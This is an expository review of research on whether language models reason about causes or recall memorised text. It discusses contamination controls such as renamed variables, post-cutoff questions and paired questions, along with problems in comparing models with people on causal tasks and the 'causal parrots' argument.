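A model's failure to reproduce a test's text is only weak evidence that it never saw the test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports finding no near-exact copies of US medical licensing questions in GPT-4's output, but warns that GPT-4 may have seen the questions anyway. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the same warning about five graphs whose variables its models mostly failed to name. A model can also retain an answer without the words around it.

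Changing the text and seeing whether the model still succeeds is more informative than testing whether the model can recall it. In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) did both. They work for Causify and were testing the company's own method, in which GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph and statistical tests check it. GPT-5.2 could not complete sentences from the papers that had introduced the test data, or name those papers from a list of variables, but this alone is weak evidence that it hadn't memorized them. The researchers also renamed the variables X1, X2 and so on, and reworded their descriptions. On weather data, the F1 score was 0.75 before the change and 0.79 after, so the method didn't depend on the original wording. GPT-5.2 could still have drawn on remembered facts about how sunlight affects the air.

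### Questions newer than the model

Testing a model on text published after its training data ended rules out memory of the exact item. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. They tested four models whose training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023. The table compares the results with those on three other tests.

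| Correct answers | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |

COPA dates from 2011, and e-CARE uses text from before 2020. ChatGPT wrote the material for CausalNet. Chi and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training and can't yet derive new causal knowledge as people do.

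The scores don't establish how much of the success is remembered text, because the tests differ in difficulty as well as age. COPA offers only two options per question. The hard version of CausalProbe includes false cause-effect pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo made up to mislead the reader. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the answers, so some apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although CausalNet is newer, so age can't be the only factor.

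Chi and colleagues tried to confirm that their questions were new to the models by looking at the least probable words in each test. The method assumes that a model assigns very low probabilities to some words in unfamiliar text, so the least probable words should have had lower probabilities in the new questions than in the old ones. For both Llama models they had higher probabilities, and Chi and colleagues seem to have read the result backwards. The publication dates are still good evidence that the models were not trained on the articles, but as Chi and colleagues acknowledge, the training text may have described a similar event.

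A fairer comparison would give the same questions to two versions of a model, one trained before the 2024 articles appeared and one trained after. The newer version might be better at everything, so researchers would also need questions from articles that neither version had seen. If the newer version's advantage were larger on the 2024 articles than on the unseen ones, memory would be the likely reason.

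### The causal fact

Kıcıman and colleagues' pairs were easy partly because people often write about such relations. To find out how much this matters, Feng and colleagues used OLMo and BLOOM, two small models whose training text is public. OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times.

OLMo was more accurate about relations that appear more often in its training text. Across six causal graphs, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85. This figure probably overstates the link, because Feng and colleagues first averaged the results over groups of relations with similar frequencies, which hides the differences within each group. BLOOM's results were less clear. On one set of relations, the correlation was only 0.01, though the rank correlation was 0.69.

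The correlation could also arise without memorisation, because a relation may be both common in text and easy to work out from other knowledge. To avoid this problem, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", so that OLMo could learn which word was the cause only from the text they inserted. They inserted each relation into documents between 0 and 1,000 times and trained OLMo on the results. Its accuracy rose with the number of insertions, with a correlation of 0.97.

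A model that remembers a causal fact from its training text can look as if it worked out the answer from the evidence in the question. Knowing the fact from reading is not a defect. Most people know that smoking causes lung cancer in the same way, and a scientist may find it useful to have a model list the known relations in a new problem.

### Replacing the words

Yu and Zhou (*Caliper*, 2026) tried to remove the facts from test questions without changing the problems. In a CLadder question about smoking and cancer, they replaced "smoking" with X1 and "cancer" with X2 and kept the numbers. They also replaced every noun in two tests without explicit causal graphs, e-CARE and a set of counterfactual questions called CRASS. The table gives average accuracy for nine large models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Hermes families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, which had to answer at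 once. The last column is for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering.

| | Original words | Words replaced | Drop, in points | DeepSeek-R1's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 | 15.1 |

Yu and Zhou conclude that current models show little evidence of reasoning over causal structure without familiar words. The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are poor evidence for this. A question might be what would have happened if a man had dropped his glass on a pillow instead of the floor. With the nouns replaced, it becomes what would have happened if X1 had dropped his X2 on X3 instead of X4. Nobody could answer that, because the answer depends on what glasses, pillows and floors are like.

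CLadder is a better test because the replaced version should still contain everything needed for the calculation, though sometimes it doesn't. One original question gives the chance that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for those who don't, and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. In the replaced version, the data still mention people who "drink coffee", but the question is about "X2 coffee". Yu and Zhou describe such phrases as mildly ungrammatical, but here the solver also has to guess that "X2" means "drinking" to connect the question to the data.

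Yu and Zhou's analysis of five smaller models on CLadder suggests that remembered facts helped. Replacing the words lowered the models' accuracy by 7.6 points on questions about interventions but not on questions about observations. Accuracy fell by 21 points in stories about vaccines and 12 in stories about smoking, topics on which a model has probably learned strong associations. In stories about water, it rose by almost 9 points.

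CLadder also has questions that already use made-up words, and replacing those words made no difference. Yu and Zhou take this as confirmation that the familiar words were what mattered. But the five models had little accuracy to lose on these questions, because three scored near chance from the start and the other two gave nearly the same answer every time.

Familiar words seemed to matter much less in the collider questions, where Gemini-2.5-Pro performed well with random strings, and in the drug experiments, where invented names hardly changed the ratings.

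### Real and fictitious passages

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every passage by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers, but kept the information a reader needs to answer the questions. Rules kept the replacements consistent, so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. The questions involve arithmetic, dates and other inferences, and are not specifically about causes.

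All nine models did worse on the fictitious passages, by between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on both kinds, with 95.7% on the real passages and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. Its error rate was nearly 80% higher on the fictitious passages, at 7.7% compared with 4.3%.

The models rarely answered from memory of the real subject. Their wrong answers to reasoning questions about a fictitious passage matched the answer for the real passage only 1% to 3% of the time. Familiarity must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the passage easier to follow or mistakes easier to notice. More reasoning didn't remove this advantage. With GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort, it was 3.1 points at the lowest level and 4.4 at the other two.

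Tighidet and colleagues also tested replacing only some of the details. Accuracy was lowest when about half the details were fictitious, and partly recovered when all of them were. This suggests that memorised facts can lower a model's accuracy when a passage contradicts them but its subject is still recognisable.

### Familiar content helps people too

In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with language models on tests of logic, including the card puzzle, which people find much easier when it is about letters and stamps. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the content fitted common beliefs about the world. A model's lower score on an abstract version of a test is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it reasons differently from people.

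To find out whether a model depends more on familiar content than people do, researchers need to give people both the original questions and the versions with replaced words. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 64% to 57% when the words are replaced. If people's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on the same questions, the model would depend less on familiar content than they do. If theirs fell only from 80% to 79%, the model's drop would be larger than theirs. Yu and Zhou tested no people, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

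A model that makes a humanlike error on an unfamiliar problem still gets it wrong, which matters to anyone relying on the answer. People and models could also do worse on unfamiliar problems for different reasons. A person may find the stamp puzzle easy because of experience with checking rules, while a model may solve it because its training text included many discussions of the puzzle.

### The published experiment

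Some tests are so well known that a model may recognise them and repeat the result. Papers about them usually report both the correct answer and the mistake most people make, so a model could have learned either one.

GPT-3's answers to the "Linda problem" show how hard it is to tell whether a model is repeating remembered text. After reading a description of Linda as outspoken and politically active, most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake. The description may have misled it, as it misleads people, or it may have learned the mistake from one of the many texts that describe people's answers. A human-like error is therefore no better evidence against memorisation than a right answer.

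Samiei and colleagues hid one clue by calling blickets "nexioms", but a model could still recognise the machine that lights up when the right objects are on it. Binz and Schulz generated new trials for the wine-cask task, so a model could not have seen those trials before. It could still have read Waldmann and Hagmayer's original paper, which had been available since 2005.

Another way to check for remembered text is to compare versions of a model trained before and after an experiment was published. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports such a comparison, using puzzles about analogies between strings of letters. One version of GPT-4 had training data up to April 2023, before the puzzles were published, and another had training data up to December 2023, after they were published. Both versions did poorly when they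 couldn't run code. When it could run code, the newer version did well on the published puzzles and on new ones with a different made-up alphabet. If the newer version had been relying on memory of the published puzzles, it should have beaten the older version when neither could run code, and it should have done worse on the new alphabet than on the published one.

This comparison is impossible for most of the classic causal experiments, because they are older than every language model. Psychologists could instead run a new experiment and test the models before publishing it. The best experiments would be ones where a theory predicts that a familiar result will disappear, because a language model that only repeated the usual finding would get them wrong. For example, the mutation sampler predicts that Markov violations will disappear when one cause prevents its effect.

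### The question pattern

Even if the item, the facts and the experiment are all new, a model may recognise the type of question and rely on its wording, as RoBERTa did after training on Corr2Cause.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents a test in which copying the answer to a similar training question always fails. The test uses pairs of questions about the same three events, with opposite answers. For example, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. One question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is "no". The other asks whether the monsoon season causes both, and the answer is "yes". A model trains on one question from each pair and takes the test on the other. In half of the pairs, the events have a different causal structure, which reverses the answers, so a model can't succeed by learning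 that the answer to one form of question is always "yes".

Wang and colleagues tested only Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 questions for each type of causal graph.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps phased out during training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

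After training on answers alone, the model scored between 52% and 66%, about the same as before, so it had apparently learned very little from the training. Wang and colleagues interpret the low scores in the first two rows as a sign that the model was matching similar questions, but a model that copied the answer from the matching training question would have got every test question wrong.

The high scores also have more than one possible explanation. A reasoning step in training might state that there is no causal path from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and that the monsoon season explains why they occur together. A model that remembered this could use it to answer the other question. Applying the remembered structure to a new question is more than copying, but the model wouldn't have to work out the structure. What the model learned was also fragile. When Wang and colleagues put irrelevant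 sentences before the reasoning steps in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points, or by 9 points if they phased out the reasoning steps.

Researchers can also catch a model that relies on familiar associations by offering those associations as wrong answers. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 new questions about replacing a missing tool. In one, the task is to carry water without a glass. The options are a plate and a fork, which often appear alongside glasses; a swimming cap, which would work; and an irrelevant item.

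The 100 people who took the test averaged 85.8% correct, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7%. GPT-4o averaged 74.5%, or 85.0% when it assessed each option before choosing. GPT-3.5's answer included the fact that a swimming cap keeps water out, but not that it could also keep water in. GPT-4o suggested turning the cap upside down.

GPT-4o can't have done this well by choosing the object that goes with the missing tool, because that object was always wrong. If it had only avoided such objects, it would have had to guess between the swimming cap and the irrelevant object, and would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o did need to know that swimming caps are waterproof and flexible, which it presumably learned from text. Gjerde and colleagues argue that it succeeded by breaking objects down into properties and applying those properties to a new purpose.

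### What each control rules out

Most of these controls rule out an explanation based on memory only when the model still succeeds. If the model fails, it may have been relying on memory, or the new version may be harder for some other reason.

| Control | Example | Explanation that success rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from after training | CausalProbe-2024, by Chi and colleagues | The model remembers the exact question | It remembers similar events or the causal fact |
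| Variables renamed and descriptions reworded | The weather data of KaPatel and colleagues | The model depends on the original wording | It knows how such variables affect each other |
| Names replaced by symbols or random strings | Caliper, by Yu and Zhou; the collider questions of Dettki and colleagues | The model relies on facts about the named variables | It recognises the type of problem |
| Fictitious versions of real passages | MemoReason, by Tighidet and colleagues | The model recites facts about the real subject | It has practised on similar passages and questions |
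| New name for a known experiment | The "nexioms" of Samiei and colleagues | The model recognises a telltale word | It recognises the design |
| Versions of a model trained before and after publication | The letter puzzles given to GPT-4 | The model needs the published problems to succeed | It learned from older problems of the same kind |
| Paired questions with opposite answers | CausalFlip, by Wang and colleagues | The model copies the answer to a similar question | It remembers how the events are related |
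| Familiar associations as wrong answers | The missing tools of Gjerde and colleagues | The model picks whatever goes with the tool | It remembers the properties of each object |
| Failed recall test | The recent graphs of Srivastava and colleagues | None | The model has memorised the text but can't reproduce it on request |

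## Whether people and models were given the same test

People and models may give different answers because they took different tests, even when no model has seen the questions before. In the collider study, for example, the researchers had to turn a computer experiment for students into text for a model.

The students studied the cover story and took a test on it. They then used a slider to answer the eleven questions, which appeared next to a diagram of the collider. This much preparation is normal. Kolvoort and colleagues, for example, had their participants study several screens of text before seeing a labelled diagram. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, the models got only one long prompt for each question, with no training phase or diagram, and answered with a number.

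These differences don't all favour the same side. The diagram should have helped the students see that the two causes were independent, so it can't explain why the students treated the causes as related. But the students' test screens showed only the essential details, while the models were given the whole story. The slider, which started at 50, may also have made the students' explaining away look weaker than it was.

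The number of questions may also matter. A student who rates the same cause twice, once with the other cause present and once with it absent, may suspect that the difference should affect the answer, and could therefore commit a Markov violation despite understanding the causes. A model given one question per prompt gets no such hint. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rehder's participants stopped committing the violations when one cause prevented its effect. Researchers could check by asking each person only one question, or by giving a model all eleven in one conversation.

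### The preprint and the published version

The collider study has two versions, a preprint and the paper published in 2025. The human data are the same in both, but the models' results differ considerably. The table shows each model's rank correlation with people and its fitted chain length in the mutation sampler, where a shorter chain means a stronger pull towards "everything present" or "everything absent".

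| | Correlation, preprint | Correlation, published | Chain length, preprint | Chain length, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | .372 | .763 | 2.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | .462 | .390 | 2.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | .626 | .658 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| Claude-3-Opus | .631 | .677 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| People | – | – | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Gemini's results changed the most between the preprint and the published version of *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* In the preprint, it failed to explain away and violated the Markov condition more than the students did. In the published version, it rated independent causes equally and showed the clearest drop in its rating of a cause when the other cause was present.

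Two of the paper's conclusions changed as well. The preprint concluded that the associative bias behind people's errors often affects models too, but the published version found little sign of this bias in three of the four models. The preprint also concluded that the models used knowledge of economics, weather and society, because all four seemed to treat one cause as stronger than the other. In the published version, only GPT-3.5 did.

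One possible explanation is the prompt. The preprint's example gives a reason for each causal link, such as the opportunities that big cities offer. The published example leaves out the reasons and adds a definition of each variable. Without the reasons, a model has less information for judging that one cause is stronger. The students had read the reasons, so in this respect the newer prompt is less like their test.

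The preprint's example also contrasts high urbanisation with "low urbanization", whereas the published one contrasts high with normal. A model may have learned that rural societies tend to be religious, so it could reasonably expect less interest in religion when urbanisation is high than when it is low, which would count as a Markov violation. The word "normal" gives the model less reason to expect this difference. The published example defines mobility as low or normal but then says that urbanisation causes high mobility. This inconsistency may be a slip in the paper rather than in the prompts.

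The results may also have changed because the models did. The preprint tested "Gemini-Pro", with no version given, and the published paper tested Gemini-Pro-1.5. But the results also changed for GPT-4o and Claude-3-Opus, which have the same names in both versions of the paper. Claude explained away more than the students did in the preprint, but in the published version its rating for a cause rose when the other cause was present. A new version of Gemini can't explain that change, though a company can also update a model without renaming it. Neither paper isolates the reason, as giving both prompts to both versions of Gemini would have done.

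The preprint says that people and models received "exactly the same information". The published version drops "exactly", and a footnote says it is an open question what an equivalent input for a model would be.

Dettki and colleagues changed the prompt again in their follow-up study. Unlike both earlier examples, theirs states that each cause can bring about the effect independently. Their abstract prompts contrast "high" with "low" instead of with "normal". Gemini-2.5-Pro gave much the same answers with the original and abstract prompts, so newer models may be less sensitive to such details.

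### What a high correlation leaves out

The two noisy-OR systems showed that a high rank correlation can hide a large difference in explaining away. It can also hide a Markov violation. The table compares an invented student who makes both of the usual errors with an invented model that makes neither. The model's ratings come from the noisy-OR system with strong causes and a small leak.

| Question | Student | Model |
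|---|---|---|
| Effect, with neither cause | 25 | 10 |
| Effect, with one cause | 70 | 82 |
| Effect, with both causes | 85 | 96 |
| C1, if C2 is present (effect unknown) | 58 | 50 |
| C1, if C2 is absent (effect unknown) | 45 | 50 |
| C1, if the effect and C2 are present | 64 | 54 |
| C1, if the effect is present and C2 unknown | 68 | 66 |
| C1, if the effect is present and C2 absent | 73 | 89 |
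| C1, if the effect is absent (three questions) | 35 | 17 |

The rank correlation between the student's answers and the model's is 0.998, even though the student's Markov violation is 13 points and the model's is zero. Their explaining-away effects also differ, at 9 points for the student and 35 for the model.

The student and the model put the three questions about explaining away in the same order, so the difference in size doesn't count. The Markov violation affects only one of the 55 pairs of questions. Most of the other pairs are easy comparisons, such as whether the effect is more likely with both causes or with neither.

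The real results show the same problem. In the published version, Gemini had the highest correlation with people and did not violate the Markov condition, while GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlation and violated it more than the students did. In the preprint, Gemini and GPT-3.5 were the only models that treated the causes as positively related, and they had the two lowest correlations. In both versions, the model with the highest correlation did not make this human error.

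Small differences in correlation mean little. Dettki, Lake and colleagues write that Claude mirrored human reasoning more closely than GPT-4o did, with a correlation of .677 against .658. Most of that gap comes from the society story, where Claude's correlation was .739 and GPT-4o's was .506. In the weather story, GPT-4o was slightly ahead.

On tests with right and wrong answers, a person and a model can also agree often by chance. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. Only agreement above that level suggests that the same questions are hard for both.

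*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends deciding which aspects of human behaviour a model is meant to capture, and stating how it is and is not comparable to people. For the collider, "humanlike" could mean that a model rates a cause about 10 points higher when an independent cause is present. A new experiment could disprove that claim much more easily than the claim that a model "reasons like people".

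### A hundred answers from one model

Researchers can average 100 people's answers to a question to learn something about other people like them. If they ask one model the same question 100 times, they learn how that model tends to answer one prompt, so its 100 answers aren't equivalent to answers from 100 participants.

Suppose that rewording a question typically changes a model's average rating by 10 points, and that its answers to any one wording typically vary by 5. The uncertainty in the overall average is then:

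standard error = √(10² / number of wordings + 5² / number of answers)

With 100 answers to one wording, the standard error is √(100 + 0.25), or about 10 points. With ten answers to each of ten wordings, it is √(10 + 0.25), or about 3.2 points. A researcher who used one wording and estimated the standard error only from the spread of the answers would get 5/√100, or 0.5 points, which is 20 times too small.

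Temperature can't turn one model into a crowd either. If a model gives candidate i a probability of pᵢ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the probability is:

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model at a temperature of 1 answers 70 with a probability of 60% and 40 with a probability of 40%, those probabilities become 55% and 45% at a temperature of 2, and 69% and 31% at 0.5. No temperature makes 40 the more likely answer, although a group of people could include many who are convinced that 40 is right.

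People also carry their beliefs from one question to the next. Suppose half of a group believes in strong causes and a small leak, and rates the likelihood of the effect at 82 when one cause is present and 10 when neither is. The other half believes in weaker causes and a larger leak, and gives ratings of 70 and 40. A model that answers each question independently could match the group's spread on both questions, yet sometimes pair 70 with 10, which nobody in the group would do. Its average ratings would match the group's, but its answers taken together might not reflect one consistent set of beliefs.

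Temperature can imitate the variation in one person's answers to a repeated question, and it can reveal preferences that are hidden at a temperature of zero. It can't reproduce differences in people's experience or in how they understand the instructions. So when Keshmirian and colleagues found the closest match to human ratings at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9, they matched a spread of ratings without simulating a population.

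The collider study used a temperature of zero to avoid repeated samples, but it still compared unlike groups. Dettki, Lake and colleagues fitted one causal Bayes net per student but 12 per model, one for each of four versions of three cover stories. The spread among a model's 12 fits shows how much the wording affected it, while the spread among the students also reflects differences between people. Testing more models helps only partly, because models from the same company may share much of their training.

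The human average may also depend on who took the test and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, warns that its averages show how paid online workers typically do at a given rate of pay. They might change if the workers were paid only for correct answers or had less time. The 48 students came from one university, so a model that differs from them might still resemble other people.

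### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should apply this distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals.

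Babies seem to know that objects fall, even though they drop their toys. In a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at a supported one, so they may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

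Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer:

- Give machines human limits. In the drug experiments, a model could see one patient at a time, as people did.
- Give people a machine's limits. One image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the classifier's labels more often than chance would predict. For the collider, people could read the model's prompt and type a number without seeing a diagram.
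- Use different tasks where the same task would measure different things. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats and money to adults.

One way to give a language model a different task is to look at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers instead of asking it a question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could not answer in the format a test required but might still show the relevant ability in those probabilities.

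Andrew Lampinen's work on grammar shows how much instructions can matter. In "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are old", "are" has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer nouns. People had done better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) report in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more complex sentences than the people had seen.

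### How much help is fair?

One argument for helping models is that people get help too. The students in the collider study had a training phase, and a model without one may fail because it misunderstands the task. Millière and Rathkopf add that a model that must answer at once can do only limited computation. It may succeed when it writes out its reasoning, as a student may solve a problem on paper but not in their head. They also warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it. A model that adds numbers in an unfamiliar way can still add, as long as its method works for new numbers.

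One argument against giving models help is that it can supply part of the answer. If the examples in a collider prompt show a cause becoming less likely once another cause is known, a model may copy the pattern without understanding why. Help can also make a claim about competence impossible to refute, since a researcher can blame each failure on the prompt and try another. And a doctor who asks a model about a drug won't first provide worked examples, so the model's performance without them is what matters to the doctor.

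Millière and Rathkopf propose a useful test for deciding which task demands to remove. A demand is incidental if it worsens performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. The test can be difficult to apply. For example, researchers disagree about whether counting is incidental in the letter puzzles that reorder the alphabet. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet, and counting may cause models more trouble. Asking a model to count positions without solving a puzzle would at least show whether counting could explain its failures.

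The distinction is clearer in the drug experiments. Tallying 100 patients is not part of judging whether a drug works, so researchers can fairly give a model the totals. Barreiro and colleagues already have ratings from people who saw such totals. Telling the model to compare the two groups' recovery rates would be unfair, because that is the principle under test. The later Corr2Cause prompts similarly gave away the method by explaining the PC algorithm.

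Before testing people and models on the collider, researchers could give both groups practice questions about a chain, with feedback. That would teach them how to use the scale and what kind of answer to give. Chains don't involve explaining away, so neither group could copy it from the examples. If models then explained away more than before, the practice would have helped by clarifying how to answer.

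### What a fair comparison needs

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about how well algorithms do relative to people depend on rigorous comparisons on the same task. The experiments on causal reasoning suggest what this requires:

- People and models should read the same text, and researchers should publish every prompt and the exact version of each model, so that others can trace the cause of a change like Gemini's.
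- Both should answer in the same way, on a scale with no starting value, unlike the students' slider.
- The instructions should say whether unmentioned causes are possible, which the collider prompts didn't.
- Both should get the same hints. Claude knew the two possible blicket rules in advance and Samiei and colleagues' participants did not, so its perfect score is not comparable with theirs.
- People should take every version of the test that models take, including those with symbols in place of familiar words, such as Yu and Zhou's.
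- Researchers should vary the problems and wording instead of repeating the same prompts, as Samiei and colleagues did with their models.
- Researchers should name the human pattern in advance and measure its direction and size, since Gemini's high correlation hid the absence of a Markov violation.
- The correct answer should vary, unlike in Carro and colleagues' test, where every drug was useless.

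## What a system trained on text can learn about causes

Even if a language model passed every fair test of causal reasoning, some researchers would say that it doesn't understand causes, because it learned only from text. Whether they are right depends partly on what "understanding" means. It could mean being able to state causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer; to apply a causal model that someone describes, as in the collider questions; or to build a new one from evidence, as in the blicket games. A system could do one of these without the others.

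### What observations leave open

The case against learning causes from text starts with Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he asks what would happen if a company doubled a price. Sales data alone are not enough to answer this, because customers may behave differently when they see the new price. Pearl concludes that a machine that only fits observed data can learn only associations, however well it fits the data.

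Bareinboim and colleagues made this idea precise in the causal hierarchy theorem. Part of their proof shows that for any causal system, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but different results when someone intervenes. In one of their examples, patients fall into four equal-sized groups.

| | Takes the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated (useless treatment) | Would recover if treated (helpful treatment) |
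|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | No | No | No |
| Group B | No | No | No | Yes |
| Group C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. The treatment might do nothing, or it might cure all the untreated patients if they took it. If the two groups are the same size, treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first case and raise it to 75% in the second. Observing more patients wouldn't show which case is true, because both produce the same data.

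Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, people can often learn about causes from observations by adding assumptions about the causal graph. In the earlier drug problem, for example, the observed recovery rates were enough once we knew that severity was a common cause.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information about interventions observations can leave out. It constructs a family of systems in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, however many variables there are. The description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. The paper offers this as one reason why training a model to predict observations needn't teach it about interventions. These systems are worst cases, however, and observations of ordinary systems may leave out much less.

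### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues apply the theorem to language models. Their main example is that air gets colder at higher altitudes. A scientist could infer this from measurements in different cities and mountain ranges. A language model can't take measurements, but its training text includes encyclopedia articles that say altitude affects temperature. If it answers a question about altitude correctly, it may be repeating such an article without inferring anything. The researchers call a model that does this a causal parrot.

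They describe this as a loophole in the theorem, because the causal facts that observations normally leave out can appear in the text a language model observes. To make the idea precise, they define a "meta" causal model, whose observable variables contain the answers to questions about interventions in another causal model.

They illustrate it with a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their numbers of Nobel laureates, which wealth probably explains. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and an independent 50% chance of having many laureates, while other countries have no chance of either. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, 50% have many laureates. But if someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, only 25% would have many laureates, the same share as now.

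The meta model has a single variable, the causal graph of the first model. Anyone who observes this variable can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and so work out that the answer is 25%, not 50%. A sentence saying that chocolate doesn't produce Nobel laureates would let them reach the same answer.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to predict that text. To prove this, they would have to identify the meta model behind the training text and show that its causal facts are the best predictions. They consider both steps practically infeasible, so they tested only whether language models give those facts as answers. A model that worked out the answers would also pass this test, so passing it can't confirm the conjecture.

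Researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-4, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT about the links in six small causal graphs, and worded each question in five ways. The models often gave wrong answers. Judging by its scores, GPT-3 found the link between altitude and temperature with only one of the five wordings. The researchers conclude that models may be parrots but "rather underwhelming ones", since they don't reliably repeat even facts they have probably read.

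### Text also reports experiments

*Causal Parrots* gives three reasons to think that language models "are not causal". The models learn from text rather than physical measurements, nobody has built explicit causal assumptions into them, and the theorem rules out causal conclusions from purely observational data.

Physical measurements have no advantage here, because a table of altitudes and temperatures is observational data and the theorem applies to it as well. The method that Zečević and colleagues mention for finding the direction of the effect assumes that the relationship is linear and that the random variation is not normally distributed. A neural network could learn causal assumptions from text without an engineer writing them in as equations.

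Text includes the results of experiments as well as observations, so the theorem does not settle what a system can learn from it. When a medical journal reports that doctors assigned a drug at random and more of the treated patients recovered, the reader learns the result of an intervention. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental results are still experimental for someone who only reads about them.

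Zečević and colleagues accept part of this. They write that it doesn't matter where a model gets a fact about an intervention, as long as it can give the right answer. They deny that a model can generalise beyond the facts it has read, but the theorem doesn't rule this out. If text supplies causal graphs and the rules for using them, a model could in principle combine the two to answer a question that nobody has written about.

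They also suggest that "understanding" a fact means learning it from measurements, and that someone who has only read it merely knows it. By that standard, most people know that smoking causes cancer without understanding it. A better reason for caution is that text contains both true and false causal claims, and a model that learns only to predict text will learn both.

### Applying a rule to new cases

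*Causal Parrots* itself contains some evidence that models can go beyond remembered facts. The researchers asked models 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all 20 right, and so did GPT-3 after seeing worked examples. However, GPT-4 may have been trained on these questions, which were already online, and a model that sees worked examples may just be copying the steps.

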